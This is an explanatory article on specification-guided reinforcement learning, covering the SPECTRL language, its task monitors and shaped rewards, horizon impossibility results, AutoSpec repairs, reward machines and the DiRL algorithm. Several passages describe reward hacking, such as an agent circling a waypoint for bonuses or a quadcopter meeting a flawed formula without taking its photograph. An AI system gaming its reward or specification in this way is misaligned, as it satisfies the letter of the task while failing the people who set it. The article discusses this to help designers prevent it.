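# Specification-guided reinforcement learning by Osbert Bastani, Rajeev Alur and Kishor Jothimurugan: SPECTRL and DiRL

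## Writing a task as a logical specification

Specification-guided reinforcement learning is a method of training robots and other agents in which the user states the task as a logical formula and a program derives the training signal from it. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Several research groups work on the specification-guided approach. Kishor Jothimurugan, Rajeev Alur and Osbert Bastani, then all at the University of Pennsylvania, introduced their version in 2019 with SPECTRL, a specification language and tool. Much of the later work became part of Jothimurugan's doctoral thesis, which Alur supervised. Bastani co-authored the papers and sat on the thesis committee. Suguman Bansal, now at Georgia Tech, joined the group's work in 2021 with DiRL, an algorithm that splits a task into subtasks.

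The usual model of an agent's environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. For a warehouse robot, a state might be its position and battery charge, and an action might be a velocity. A policy is the rule that picks the next action, and is now usually a neural network. Running a policy produces a rollout, the sequence of states and actions the agent went through. The learning algorithm is given the states and actions but not the probabilities, so it has to try actions in the real environment or in a simulator.

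A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, and the learner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. When a task has no fixed end, rewards are normally discounted, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value, and one 1,000 steps away keeps almost none.

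### The case against hand-written rewards

Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a conference tutorial, that writing a reward function forces the user to specify what the agent should accomplish and guide its learning with the same set of numbers. These two jobs conflict. An article of the same title in *Communications of the ACM* describes a warehouse robot that must deliver boxes without collisions. The robot may never move if it is rewarded only for avoiding obstacles, and it may take dangerous shortcuts if delivery earns too much reward. The instruction "deliver the boxes safely" doesn't specify how much weight to give delivery relative to safety.

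Another problem is that some tasks require memory. Suppose the robot must go to a room and come back. It passes through the same corridor twice, and the right direction depends on whether it has already been to the room. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, it is the same on both trips for the same state and action, so the user has to add a variable to the state that records progress.

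An agent may also collect reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Jothimurugan's thesis, *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2023), lists this among the consequences of a poor reward function. Rewarding intermediate goals, the obvious way to help a struggling learner, makes the reward function easier to get wrong. For example, an agent that earns a bonus on every visit to a waypoint may collect the most reward by returning to it repeatedly.

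A formula separates the description of the task from the guidance. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) adds two advantages. Anyone can check a trained policy against the formula, independently of the training. The learner also has the whole formula before training starts, whereas it discovers rewards only by exploring, so it can use the formula's structure, which DiRL depends on.

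### The SPECTRL language

Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a paper first presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2019, define a language with only four constructs. Its building blocks are predicates, yes-or-no tests on a single state. The user can supply any such test. Typical ones are "reach x", true when the robot is within distance 1 of the point x (measured as the largest difference in any coordinate), and "avoid O", true when the robot is outside the region O. Predicates combine with "and" and "or". A specification φ then has one of these forms, where b is a predicate:

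```
φ ::= achieve b  |  φ ensuring b  |  φ1 ; φ2  |  φ1 or φ2
```

Each form is true or false of a whole rollout:

- "achieve b" is true if at least one state in the rollout satisfies b.
- "φ ensuring b" is true if the rollout satisfies φ and every one of its states satisfies b.
- "φ1 ; φ2" is true if some cut divides the rollout into an earlier part that satisfies φ1 and a later part that satisfies φ2.
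- "φ1 or φ2" is true if the rollout satisfies either formula.

The running example in the SPECTRL paper is a robot that must reach q, then reach p, while avoiding an obstacle O and keeping some fuel in the tank:

```
(achieve reach q ; achieve reach p) ensuring (avoid O and fuel > 0)
```

For example, let q be the point (0, 8), let p be the point (8, 8), and let the obstacle O be the rectangle between them with x from 3 to 5 and y from 6 to 10. The following rollout goes around the obstacle.

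| State | Position | Fuel | reach q | reach p | avoid O and fuel > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | (0, 0) | 10 | no | no | yes |
| s1 | (0, 4) | 8 | no | no | yes |
| s2 | (0, 7.5) | 6 | yes | no | yes |
| s3 | (4, 4) | 4 | no | no | yes |
| s4 | (8, 7.5) | 2 | no | yes | yes |

If we split the rollout after s2, the earlier part contains a state near q and the later part contains a state near p, so the sequence holds. The last column is "yes" throughout, so the constraint also holds, and the formula is true. If we change only s3, to (4, 8), the robot still visits q and then p, but s3 is now inside O, and a single state inside O makes the formula false.

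In the formula above, "ensuring" applies to the whole rollout. If it were attached only to "achieve reach q", it would no longer apply once the robot had reached q, and the straight line through the obstacle would satisfy the specification.

The learner's objective is to maximize the satisfaction probability, which is the probability that a rollout of the policy makes the formula true. Maximizing this probability doesn't guarantee success, and in a hard environment the best policy may succeed only six times in ten. The objective also treats all failures alike, so a rollout that ends in a collision counts the same as one in which the robot runs out of time. A user who cares about the difference has to express it some other way.

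SPECTRL is a restricted language related to linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for describing how programs behave over time. Bastani, Alur and Jothimurugan restricted the logic so that their compiler could turn any formula into a reward with partial credit. The main loss is that SPECTRL cannot express endless repetition, such as "patrol this area again and again, forever", which LTL can.

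### Why the user should fix a horizon

That loss is smaller than it looks, because learning to satisfy formulas over infinite runs has fundamental problems of its own. Because of two impossibility results, the authors advise practitioners to fix a horizon, a maximum number of steps H, and judge only what happens within it.

Alur and colleagues proved in 2021 that when the environment's probabilities are unknown, some infinite-horizon specifications have no equivalent discounted reward. The tutorial illustrates the problem with a tiny MDP and the task "eventually reach the goal". Action 1 leads straight to the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise to a dead end. Action 2 leads to a waiting state, from which the agent moves to the goal with a small probability ε at each step. With ε = 0.001, action 2 takes about a thousand steps on average, but it succeeds with probability 1, so it is the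 right choice for this task.

If the reward is 1 for every step spent in the goal and γ = 0.99, staying in the goal forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Action 1 reaches the goal after one step in half of all runs, so its value is γ/(2(1 − γ)) = 49.5. Action 2 is worth εγ²/[(1 − γ)(1 + γε − γ)], or about 8.9. A learner that maximises this reward perfectly will therefore pick action 1, which fails half the time.

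A discount factor closer to 1 would fix this case, because action 2 scores higher whenever γ exceeds 1/(1 + ε), here roughly 0.999. But the user has to choose γ without knowing ε, and for every γ below 1, a small enough ε reverses the ranking again.

Jothimurugan's thesis proves that a cleverer reward would not do better. The proof starts with a version of the MDP in which action 1 always reaches the goal and action 2 waits forever. Any faithful reward must score action 1 higher by some definite margin. If the probabilities then change very slightly, so that action 1 occasionally fails and the waiting state has a tiny chance of releasing the agent, action 2 becomes the better choice because it now succeeds with certainty. But the release comes so late that discounting makes whatever follows it negligible. The discounted totals therefore change too little to close that margin, and the reward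 still favours action 1. The argument doesn't limit how the reward works, so it also covers rewards that depend on the entire history.

Learning directly from the formula, without rewards, does not help much either. A learner has a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee if it very likely has a near-optimal policy after a number of samples that depends only on the size of the MDP and the desired accuracy and confidence. Such learners exist for discounted rewards, but Alur and colleagues proved that none exists for infinite-horizon safety tasks ("never leave the safe region"). The same holds even for "eventually reach g".

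To see why, picture an agent that can either stay where it is or move to a side room with no way back. In world A, only the side room has an exit to the goal, which opens with probability x at each step. In world B, only the starting place has such an exit. Moving is right in A and hopeless in B. Suppose the learner's budget is a million samples and x is one in a hundred million. Then with probability about 99% the learner never sees an exit open in either world. It has the same data in both cases and returns the same policy, which is wrong in one of them. A bigger budget does not change anything, since x can always be smaller. (Randomising between the two actions only postpones the problem, for the same reason.)

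Working at the same time, Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if its truth can be determined from some fixed number of initial steps.

Guarantees are possible again if the learner knows something about the environment in advance. In their tutorial, Jothimurugan and colleagues list several kinds of knowledge that suffice: which transitions are possible, a lower bound on every non-zero transition probability, the mixing time (roughly, how fast the process settles into its long-run behaviour), or statistical bounds on the length of runs. For example, if any existing exit opens with probability at least 0.01 at each step, the chance that it stays closed for 459 steps is below 1%, so a learner that has seen no opening by then can stop waiting.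 Similar knowledge would let the user pick a discount factor close enough to 1. Such knowledge may not be available for a real robot's environment.

A policy can also be scored by its long-run average reward per step, which, unlike discounted reward, does not fade with time. In 2021, Alur and colleagues left open whether every LTL formula has an equivalent reward of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) proved that it does, provided the reward can use a finite memory of what has happened so far. The paper illustrates the need for memory with a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. Without memory, a car that has made its one visit and a car that never goes earn the same long-run average. The paper also proves that a learner can converge to an optimal policy for any LTL formula, which was another of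 the open problems from 2021. This convergence is in the limit, with no bound on how long it takes, and the PAC result shows that there cannot be one.

A fixed horizon removes both difficulties. If the reward is 1 at the end of the rollout when the formula is true and 0 otherwise, the expected reward equals the satisfaction probability, so PAC guarantees for finite-horizon rewards carry over. Learning from a single reward at the end is very slow in practice, so SPECTRL instead compiles a reward that gives partial credit.

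The choice of H can change which action is better. In the earlier waiting-state example with ε = 0.001, action 2 reaches the goal within H = 100 steps in only about 9% of runs, so action 1 is correctly the better choice. The two actions are equally likely to succeed when H is just under 700, and at H = 5,000 action 2 succeeds more than 99% of the time. A horizon therefore still favours speed, much as a discount factor does, but the user sets the deadline explicitly, in steps, and can judge whether it suits the task.

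### How a specification goes wrong

A rollout can satisfy a formula even if the user would call it a failure. One intended use of SPECTRL is to have a quadcopter fly to q, take a photograph and return to its owner. The formula above contains nothing about photographs, so a quadcopter that clips the edge of the region around q at full speed and turns for home satisfies it. The semantics also depend only on recorded states. In the numerical example, a robot fast enough to get from (2.5, 8) to (5.5, 8) in one step would pass straight through the obstacle and still satisfy the formula.

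Errors like these still allow reward hacking. The agent can score well only by making the formula true, but it will do so in whatever way is easiest. However, a one-line formula is easier to inspect than a page of reward code, and the user can test it on a few recorded rollouts before training anything. The software must also be able to evaluate each predicate in every state. This is easy when the state is a pair of coordinates, but not when a robot perceives the world through a camera. The authors list such raw inputs among the directions for future work.

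Another kind of error leaves the formula logically correct but useless as guidance. Suppose the task is to reach a middle region and then a goal, and the middle region includes a pit that the robot cannot leave. The formula is correctly false for rollouts that end in the pit. But an algorithm that trains on one subtask at a time gives full credit for entering the middle region anywhere, even in the pit, where the next subtask is impossible.

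*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (2026), by Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, who did not work on SPECTRL, presents AutoSpec, a tool for repairing specifications of this sort. AutoSpec runs on top of a learner that handles SPECTRL subtasks separately. When the learned policy for a subtask succeeds less often than a user-set threshold, AutoSpec collects rollouts of that policy and tries four repairs in turn, keeping the first that lifts success above the threshold. The paper reports separate tests of the four repairs in simulated navigation tasks, each built to contain a particular flaw.

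| Repair | What it changes | Flaw in the test | Success before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqRefine | Shrinks the target to the area that the agent has actually reached | Target region includes a trap | 15% to 85% |
| SeqRefine | Adds places where rollouts failed to the region to avoid | Shortest route runs through a dangerous passage | 30% to 75% |
| AddRefine | Inserts a waypoint taken from the middle of successful rollouts | Route too long for one policy | 20% to 90% |
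| PastRefine | Keeps only the starting states from which the agent tends to succeed | Some starting states are hopeless | 40% to 80% |
| OrRefine | Adds a detour through another region already in the specification | Direct route blocked | From 0%; no final figure given |

In a larger test with 100 rooms and random walls and target regions, DiRL alone levelled off at a success rate of about 20%, while DiRL with AutoSpec reached about 60%. Adding AutoSpec raised the average training time from 240 to 390 seconds. The gain in success rate is large, but it comes from only five random seeds, and 60% is still far below the authors' 99% threshold.

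Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every repair is sound: any rollout that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original. They do not claim that AutoSpec always finds a repair when one exists, and they point out that no sound method can, because the general problem is undecidable. AutoSpec also needs some successes to learn from. Paired with LSTS, a learner that divides its training among all subtasks at once, it made no progress in a 100-room task because several subtasks never produced a successful rollout.

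Soundness is relative to the formula the user wrote, which limits how well a tool like AutoSpec can correct a formula that doesn't match the user's intent. The quadcopter that skips its photograph satisfies its formula with probability near 1, so AutoSpec would not repair the formula. AutoSpec also can't loosen a formula that wrongly forbids what the user wanted, since every repair makes the specification stricter.

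The *Communications of the ACM* article closes with the caveat that the user has to supply an appropriate specification, and that the method brings its full benefit only when the task has a natural logical structure. If the whole task is to reach one region that is hard to get to, the formula is a single "achieve" that can't be split into simpler parts, and an ordinary reward would do about as well.

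## Turning the specification into a reward: SPECTRL

SPECTRL compiles a formula into a reward that gives partial credit, which an ordinary learning algorithm can then maximise. Jothimurugan and colleagues compare this to compiling source code into machine code.

### Scoring a whole rollout

If the reward only records whether a rollout satisfies the specification, the learner gets no useful feedback until its first success. The compiler therefore starts from quantitative semantics, which score rollouts by how strongly they satisfy or violate the formula. The user supplies a score for each basic predicate, which must be positive exactly when the predicate is true. In the running example, a robot must reach q and then p while avoiding the obstacle O and keeping some fuel. There, "reach q" scores 1 minus the distance to q, "avoid O" scores the distance to O, and "fuel > 0" scores the fuel level.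 Two predicates joined by "and" receive the smaller of their scores, and two joined by "or" receive the larger.

The four constructs of the language then score a rollout as follows:

```
achieve b       the highest score of b in any state
φ ensuring b    the minimum of φ's score and the lowest score of b in any state
φ1 ; φ2         for each cut, the minimum of φ1's score before it and
                φ2's score after it; then the maximum over all cuts
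φ1 or φ2        the maximum of the two scores
```

In the rollout that goes around the obstacle, the robot comes within 0.5 of q and later within 0.5 of p, so each "reach" scores 0.5. Its smallest distance to O is 2 and its lowest fuel level is 2. The whole formula scores the minimum of these numbers, 0.5, which is positive, so the formula is true. If the robot enters O, "avoid O" scores 0, so the minimum can't be positive and the formula is false.

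Li, Vasile and Belta had already used scores of this kind as rewards in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016). They defined a language called truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL) and gave the learner the formula's score at the end of each rollout. They trained a Baxter robot arm to put bread in a toaster, and the learned policy succeeded in all ten trials. With a hand-tuned reward, the robot failed because it never learned when to open its gripper.

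Li and colleagues also warn about scale. Because the score is a minimum, only the lowest-scoring part of the formula affects it at any moment, and the learner can end up working only on a part measured in larger units. They therefore rescaled the gripper reading by hand. SPECTRL requires the same care. A "reach" score can never exceed 1, so in the example above the fuel level affects the total only when the tank is almost empty.

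Another problem with using the score directly as the reward is that the best cut can be chosen only once the whole rollout is known, but the robot has to act before then. A policy that sees only position and fuel may also have no way to tell whether the robot has already been to q.

### The task monitor

The compiler produces a task monitor, an automaton with numerical registers that runs alongside the robot. For the q-then-p task, the monitor has four states, numbered 1 to 4 here, and four registers, x1 to x4.

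| State | Situation | Condition for moving on | Effect of moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q not yet reached | Robot within distance 1 of q | Go to 2; x1 becomes the score of "reach q" |
| 2 | q reached | x1, x3 and x4 all positive | Go to 3 |
| 3 | Constraints checked, p still to come | Robot within distance 1 of p | Go to 4; x2 becomes the score of "reach p" |
| 4 | p reached (final) | None | Reward is the minimum of x1 to x4 |

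At every step, x3 keeps the smallest distance to the obstacle so far and x4 the lowest fuel level so far. The monitor can also stay in its current state at any step, and a direct transition from 2 to 4 allows for a robot that gets from q to p in a single step. On the same rollout, the monitor runs like this:

| Robot state | Position | Monitor transition | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
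| s0 | (0, 0) | stays in 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| s1 | (0, 4) | stays in 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| s2 | (0, 7.5) | 1 to 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| s3 | (4, 4) | 2 to 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| s4 | (8, 7.5) | 3 to 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

The final reward is min(0.5, 0.5, 2, 2) = 0.5, the same as the score computed in hindsight.

The compiler builds the monitor from the parts of the formula, much as a regular expression is compiled into an automaton. An "achieve" becomes two states and a register. An "ensuring" adds a register that holds a running minimum. A sequence links the final states of one monitor to the initial state of the next, and "or" merges the initial states of two monitors into one. The resulting monitor has no cycles except self-loops, so every transition to a different state is progress towards a final state.

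### Letting the policy advance the monitor

Suppose the robot has just entered the region around q, at distance 0.9 from its centre. If the monitor moves to state 2 now, x1 is fixed at 0.1 and the final reward can't exceed 0.1. If the monitor waits, the robot can get closer and earn a higher reward, but it uses up time and fuel. The better choice depends on what happens later, so no fixed rule can determine it.

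SPECTRL lets the policy choose which monitor transitions to take. It builds an augmented MDP in which a state consists of the robot's state, the monitor state and the register values, and an action consists of a velocity and a monitor transition. The policy may pick only transitions whose conditions hold. By Theorem 3.1 of the SPECTRL paper, a rollout satisfies the formula if and only if some choice of monitor transitions gives it a positive final reward. After training, the monitor stays attached to the policy and serves as its memory.

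The policy has a separate small neural network for each monitor state, so the network that steers the robot towards q shares no weights with the one that steers it towards p. Each network takes the robot's state and the registers as input. It outputs a velocity, along with a score for each transition out of its monitor state, and the policy takes the permitted transition with the highest score.

Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani trained these networks with augmented random search. This algorithm changes all the weights in random directions, runs the resulting policies and moves the weights in the directions that gave higher rewards. It needs only one number per rollout, so it suits a reward that depends on the whole rollout.

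### Partial credit for unfinished rollouts

So far, a rollout that never reaches a final monitor state has a reward of minus infinity. At the start of training nearly all rollouts are like that, and the learner can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. The compiler therefore gives an unfinished rollout this shaped reward:

```
closeness + 2·C_u·(d − D) + C_l
```

- Closeness is the best score that any condition for leaving the last monitor state reached while the monitor was in that state.
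- d is the depth of that monitor state, meaning the number of transitions on the longest path to it from the start.
- D is the greatest depth in the monitor, here 3.
- C_u is an upper bound on the absolute value of closeness.
- C_l is a number below the reward of every finished rollout.

Let C_u = 10 and C_l = 0. A robot that gets only as close as distance 4 to q ends at depth 0 with closeness 1 − 4 = −3, so its rollout scores −3 + 20 × (0 − 3) + 0 = −63. A robot that reaches q, passes the check and gets as close as distance 6 to p ends at depth 2 with closeness −5, so its rollout scores −5 + 20 × (2 − 3) + 0 = −25. The reward for the finished rollout above is still 0.5.

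The factor 2C_u makes this ordering work. Closeness lies between −C_u and C_u, a range of width 2C_u, and each extra level of depth raises the score by that whole width. A deeper rollout therefore never scores below a shallower one, however close the shallower one came to its next transition. (C_l = 0 keeps the arithmetic simple. A robot that reaches p after its fuel level has dropped below zero finishes with a negative reward, so in practice C_l has to be lower, which shifts all unfinished scores down equally.)

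Ranking by depth can favour a robot that hits the obstacle over one that avoids it. The move from state 1 to state 2 tests only whether the robot is near q, so a robot that flies through the obstacle still reaches depth 1, even though x3 will stay at 0 and the monitor can never leave state 2. Its rollout scores 0 − 40 = −40, while a robot that avoids the obstacle and stops just short of q scores at most −60. Both violate the formula, but because the crash scores higher, a learner could settle on the route through the obstacle before it finds the way around. Similarly, when the formula offers a choice, closeness measures progress towards the nearest option, so the learner may commit to a branch from which the rest of the task is impossible.

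### The guarantee and its limit

By Theorem 3.2, if one rollout has a higher reward than another before shaping, it also has a higher reward after shaping. If two unfinished rollouts end at different depths, the deeper one's shaped reward is at least as high as the other's.

Both statements compare single rollouts. In a deterministic environment, a policy without randomness always produces the same rollout, so the policy with the best shaped reward is also the best one before shaping. Together with Theorem 3.1, this means that an optimal policy satisfies the specification whenever that is possible.

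In a random environment, a policy produces many different rollouts, and the learner maximises their average reward. Scoring every successful rollout above every failed one does not ensure that the more reliable policy has the higher average, because the average also depends on the size of the scores. Suppose one policy always satisfies the formula with a score of 0.1, for an average of 0.1. Another satisfies it 60% of the time with a score of 0.9 and otherwise scores −0.1, for an average of 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.5. Maximising the average therefore selects the second policy, even though it fails 40% of the time. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure would rank the two correctly, but it would again leave the learner without partial credit.

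Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani restrict their claim to deterministic environments, but they report from experiments that the method also works well in random ones.

### The experiments

The main test is a simulated robot moving on a plane. Noise is added to every movement, so the guarantee does not cover this test. The robot starts at (5, 0) with 7 units of fuel and can move up to 1 unit per step in each coordinate, and each rollout lasts 40 steps. Its fuel use depends on its speed and its distance from the y-axis. A square obstacle with x and y from 4 to 6 stands between the start and the first target, and all seven specifications require the robot to avoid it.

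| Task | Targets | SPECTRL runs that came close to 100% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 10) | 5 of 5 |
| 2 | (5, 10), without running out of fuel | 5 of 5 |
| 3 | (5, 10), then (5, 0) | 5 of 5 |
| 4 | (5, 10) or (10, 0), then (10, 10) | 5 of 5 |
| 5 | (5, 10), (5, 0), (10, 0) | 5 of 5 |
| 6 | (5, 10), (5, 0), (10, 0), (10, 10) | 4 of 5 |
| 7 | (5, 10), (5, 0), (10, 0), (10, 10), (0, 0) | 4 of 5 |

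Jothimurugan and colleagues report that one of the five runs fell short on each of the two longest tasks. The learning curves don't show these failures because, for every task, they leave out the best and worst runs and average the other three. Task 7 also has a tight step limit. Its legs add up to 45 units from centre to centre, more than the robot can cover in 40 steps, so it has to turn for the next target soon after entering each region.

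The paper compares SPECTRL with two methods that each use a single network for the whole task. The first uses TLTL's score directly as the reward and, like SPECTRL, is trained with augmented random search. In at least some runs, it did about as well as SPECTRL on tasks 1, 3 and 4, though it learned more slowly on 1 and 4. The second, constrained cross-entropy, maximises a reward subject to constraints. It performed worse when task 2 added the fuel limit to the obstacle.

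Both did poorly on tasks 5 to 7, which require memory. At (5, 0), for example, the robot should head for (5, 10) if it has not been there yet and for (10, 0) if it has. SPECTRL's policy can tell from the monitor state whether the robot has visited (5, 10).

A further comparison removed the partial credit and kept everything else, including the monitor and the separate networks. Random search then learned nothing unless it found, by chance, a policy that reached a final monitor state, and performance fell most on the long sequences. This is good evidence that the shaping itself matters.

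The evidence that SPECTRL beats TLTL is weaker. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), one reviewer suggested that a small change, adding some history to the state, might let TLTL handle tasks with memory. The paper does not test this change. The same reviewer found the tasks simple and noted that TLTL had already run on a real robot arm. Another reviewer asked whether distance-based credit could trap the robot behind a physical barrier, and later accepted the authors' reply that their test environment already contained an obstacle. But that obstacle is a small square that a robot can get around without moving far from its target, so a long wall would be a harder test.

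The last experiment uses cart-pole, a standard simulation in which a cart balances a pole. The specification requires the cart to move right to position 0.5 and then back to 0 while keeping the pole within 12 degrees of vertical. In results averaged over three runs, SPECTRL learned the task, TLTL learned it more slowly, and constrained cross-entropy did not learn it. Reviewers had asked for cart-pole baselines, which were missing from the version of the paper they saw.

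### Reward machines

The task monitor most closely resembles the reward machine, which Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced a year before SPECTRL in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A reward machine is an automaton that changes state when certain events happen, such as "the robot has picked up the coffee", and can give a different reward in each state. One difference is that the user designs the automaton in the 2018 paper, while SPECTRL compiles it from a formula.

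SPECTRL's automaton also differs from a reward machine in having registers, which hold real numbers that the final reward depends on. A reward machine has only a finite number of states, so it can't count how often an event has happened or store the smallest distance to an obstacle.

Reward machines have some advantages over SPECTRL. They can contain loops, so they can reward a robot for patrolling four rooms forever, which no SPECTRL formula can express. In any state of the machine, the user can define a reward that depends on the robot's position, such as credit for getting closer to a target. Toro Icarte and colleagues also provide a learning algorithm, QRM, that keeps separate value estimates for each machine state. After every step, QRM works out what reward the agent would have received in each machine state and updates the estimates for all of them. If the environment is small enough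 to store the estimates in a table, QRM is guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy, even in a random environment, but this guarantee doesn't hold with neural networks.

The difference in who supplies the automaton disappeared in the same year SPECTRL was published, when *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) showed how to translate LTL and several other formal languages into reward machines automatically. Jothimurugan objects in his thesis that machines generated this way give sparse rewards. Camacho and colleagues address this with potential-based shaping, an older technique that assigns a number to each state and rewards the agent for the change in that number at every step. These rewards largely cancel out over a rollout, so the optimal policy stays the same even in random environments, where SPECTRL's shaping does not guarantee this. But a machine generated from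 a formula reacts only to yes-or-no events, so credit based on its states alone is the same whether the robot is 4 units from q or 40, whereas SPECTRL's closeness term rewards every step towards q.

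## Splitting the task into subtasks: abstract value iteration and DiRL

A robot starts in the bottom-left corner of a building with nine rooms. It must visit either the top-left or the bottom-right room, then go to the top-right room. The bottom-right room is easier to reach, but walls block the direct path from there to the top-right room. SPECTRL's shaped reward gives equal credit for reaching either first room, so the robot may learn to go to the easier one and get stuck. Choosing well requires estimating how likely the robot is to reach the top-right room from each.

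Jothimurugan, Bastani and Alur (2021), in *Abstract Value Iteration for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem in maze tests, where SPECTRL had a choice between two sequences of subgoals and sometimes learned the wrong one. Their alternative, abstract value iteration, trains a separate policy for each short leg, measures how well each policy works and then plans a route. DiRL, from the same year, applies this approach to logical specifications.

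### Abstract value iteration

The user marks subgoal regions, such as the doorways of a maze. The algorithm then learns options, which here are policies that start in one region and stop when the robot enters another. This gives a small abstract problem in which the regions are the states and the options are the actions. Value iteration solves it by repeatedly recomputing each region's value from the values of the regions its options lead to.

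The calculation is exact only if an option works equally well from every state in a region, which is usually not the case. For example, in a doorway, a robot that cannot reverse can drive into the next room if it faces that room, but must first turn around if it faces the other way. Both states belong to the same region, so the region alone doesn't determine what happens next, and the abstract problem is not an MDP.

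Robust abstract value iteration (R-AVI) plans for the worst case. For each region and option, it uses the lowest transition probability and the lowest reward from any state in the region. Let n be the number of regions, ε_T the largest gap between the best and worst (discounted) transition probabilities, and ε_R the same gap for rewards. Compared with the best plan that uses the same options, R-AVI's plan loses at most

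```
[(1 − γ)·ε_R + n·ε_T] / [(1 − γ)·(1 − γ − n·ε_T)]
```

With γ = 0.95, 10 regions and both gaps at 0.001, the bound allows a loss of about 5. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, no policy can earn more than 1, so the bound is useless. The bound falls to about 0.04 when both gaps are 0.00001, but few real doorways are that uniform. The theory is more useful as advice to keep regions small and put them at bottlenecks that every route passes through.

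The worst cases are also intractable to compute exactly when states are continuous. The practical algorithm is alternating abstract value iteration (A-AVI), which has no guarantee. It trains options from an assumed distribution of starting states, plans with them, and runs the plan to find the states in which the robot actually enters each region. It then adds those states to the distribution and repeats.

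Jothimurugan and colleagues tested A-AVI in two mazes and on three tasks for a simulated four-legged "ant", with 10 runs each. It clearly beat every baseline in both mazes and in AntFall, where the ant must push a block into a chasm to form a bridge, but not in the other two ant tasks. Without the alternation, it did poorly because the robot often got stuck against walls at the edges of regions, in states that the initial distribution rarely included.

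Doorways gave the highest discounted reward of the three kinds of region in the maze tests. With small squares at the room centres, the policies also reached the goal reliably but took longer, probably because the robot could not cut diagonally across rooms. Regions that filled whole rooms did poorly, which suggests that being small matters more than being at a bottleneck.

### From formula to graph

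In abstract value iteration, the user has to supply the regions. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, derive them from a SPECTRL formula instead. Their algorithm, DiRL, first builds an abstract graph, a directed graph without cycles. Its vertices are subgoal regions and its edges are subtasks, each with a constraint that must hold along the way. Each SPECTRL construct has its own rule:

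- "achieve b" gives a start vertex, a final vertex whose region is the set of states that satisfy b, and an edge between them.
- "φ ensuring b" keeps the graph of φ, adds b to the constraint on every edge and removes the states that violate b from every subgoal region.
- "φ1 ; φ2" links each final vertex of φ1's graph to the vertices that came directly after φ2's start vertex, which disappears. On a linking edge, any constraint from φ1 applies first and any constraint from φ2 takes over later.
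- "φ1 or φ2" merges the two start vertices and keeps the final vertices of both graphs.

A rollout satisfies the formula if and only if it follows some path in the formula's graph from the start vertex to a final vertex and respects the constraints. The graph has at most one more vertex than the formula has operators.

Let S0 be the starting room, S1 the top-left room, S2 the bottom-right room and S3 the top-right room. With an obstacle O on the left side of the building, the task from the start of this section is:

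```
((achieve S1 or achieve S2) ; achieve S3) ensuring avoid O
```

Its graph has four edges: S0→S1, S0→S2, S1→S3 and S2→S3. The formula contains no information about walls, so S2→S3 looks as good as any other edge until DiRL tries it.

### Planning during training

The weight of an edge is −log(p), where p is the probability that the edge's policy completes its subtask. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the path with the lowest total weight has the highest product of success probabilities.

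DiRL searches for this path with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. At each step, the algorithm takes the unprocessed vertex nearest to the start and examines its outgoing edges. The edge weights are normally known in advance, but DiRL trains an edge's policy only when the search needs that edge's weight, then estimates the policy's success probability from sampled rollouts.

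This order also determines the states from which each policy starts training. When the search processes a vertex, DiRL already has a chain of trained policies that leads there. It runs the chain and trains the next policies starting from the states the robot reaches. Each policy on the final route has therefore trained on the same kind of states that it will encounter in use.

The following table works through the nine-room task with made-up success rates.

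| Vertex processed | Edges trained, with success rates | Best route to S3 so far |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | S0→S1: 0.9; S0→S2: 0.95 | None |
| S2 | S2→S3: 0.05 | Through S2: 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 |
| S1 | S1→S3: 0.9 | Through S1: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| S3 | None; the search ends | Through S1: 0.81 |

The search processes S2 first because it is the easier room to reach. The next leg, S2→S3, almost always fails, so the search goes back to S1 and returns the route through S1. DiRL has to train all four edges. If S2→S3 had succeeded 96% of the time, the route through S2 would have scored 0.912. The search would then have reached S3 before processing S1, and DiRL would never have trained S1→S3.

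The result is a path policy, which runs the first edge policy until the robot enters S1 and then switches to the second. Its only memory is the current edge. Each edge policy is trained with a simple shaped reward, the score of the target predicate plus a penalty whenever the constraint's score is negative. The planner uses measured success rates instead of these scores. At least in the choice between routes, this avoids a weakness of SPECTRL, where a policy can fail often and still earn a high average reward.

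### What the theorem guarantees

A path policy satisfies the specification with probability at least e^(−c), where c is the total cost of its path (Theorem 4.2 of the DiRL paper). This bound equals the product of the edges' success probabilities, which is 0.81 in the example. The true probability can be higher because a rollout that leaves the planned path may still satisfy the specification by another path. Unlike SPECTRL's guarantee, this one also covers random environments. DiRL estimates the costs from samples, so the 0.81 is itself an estimate.

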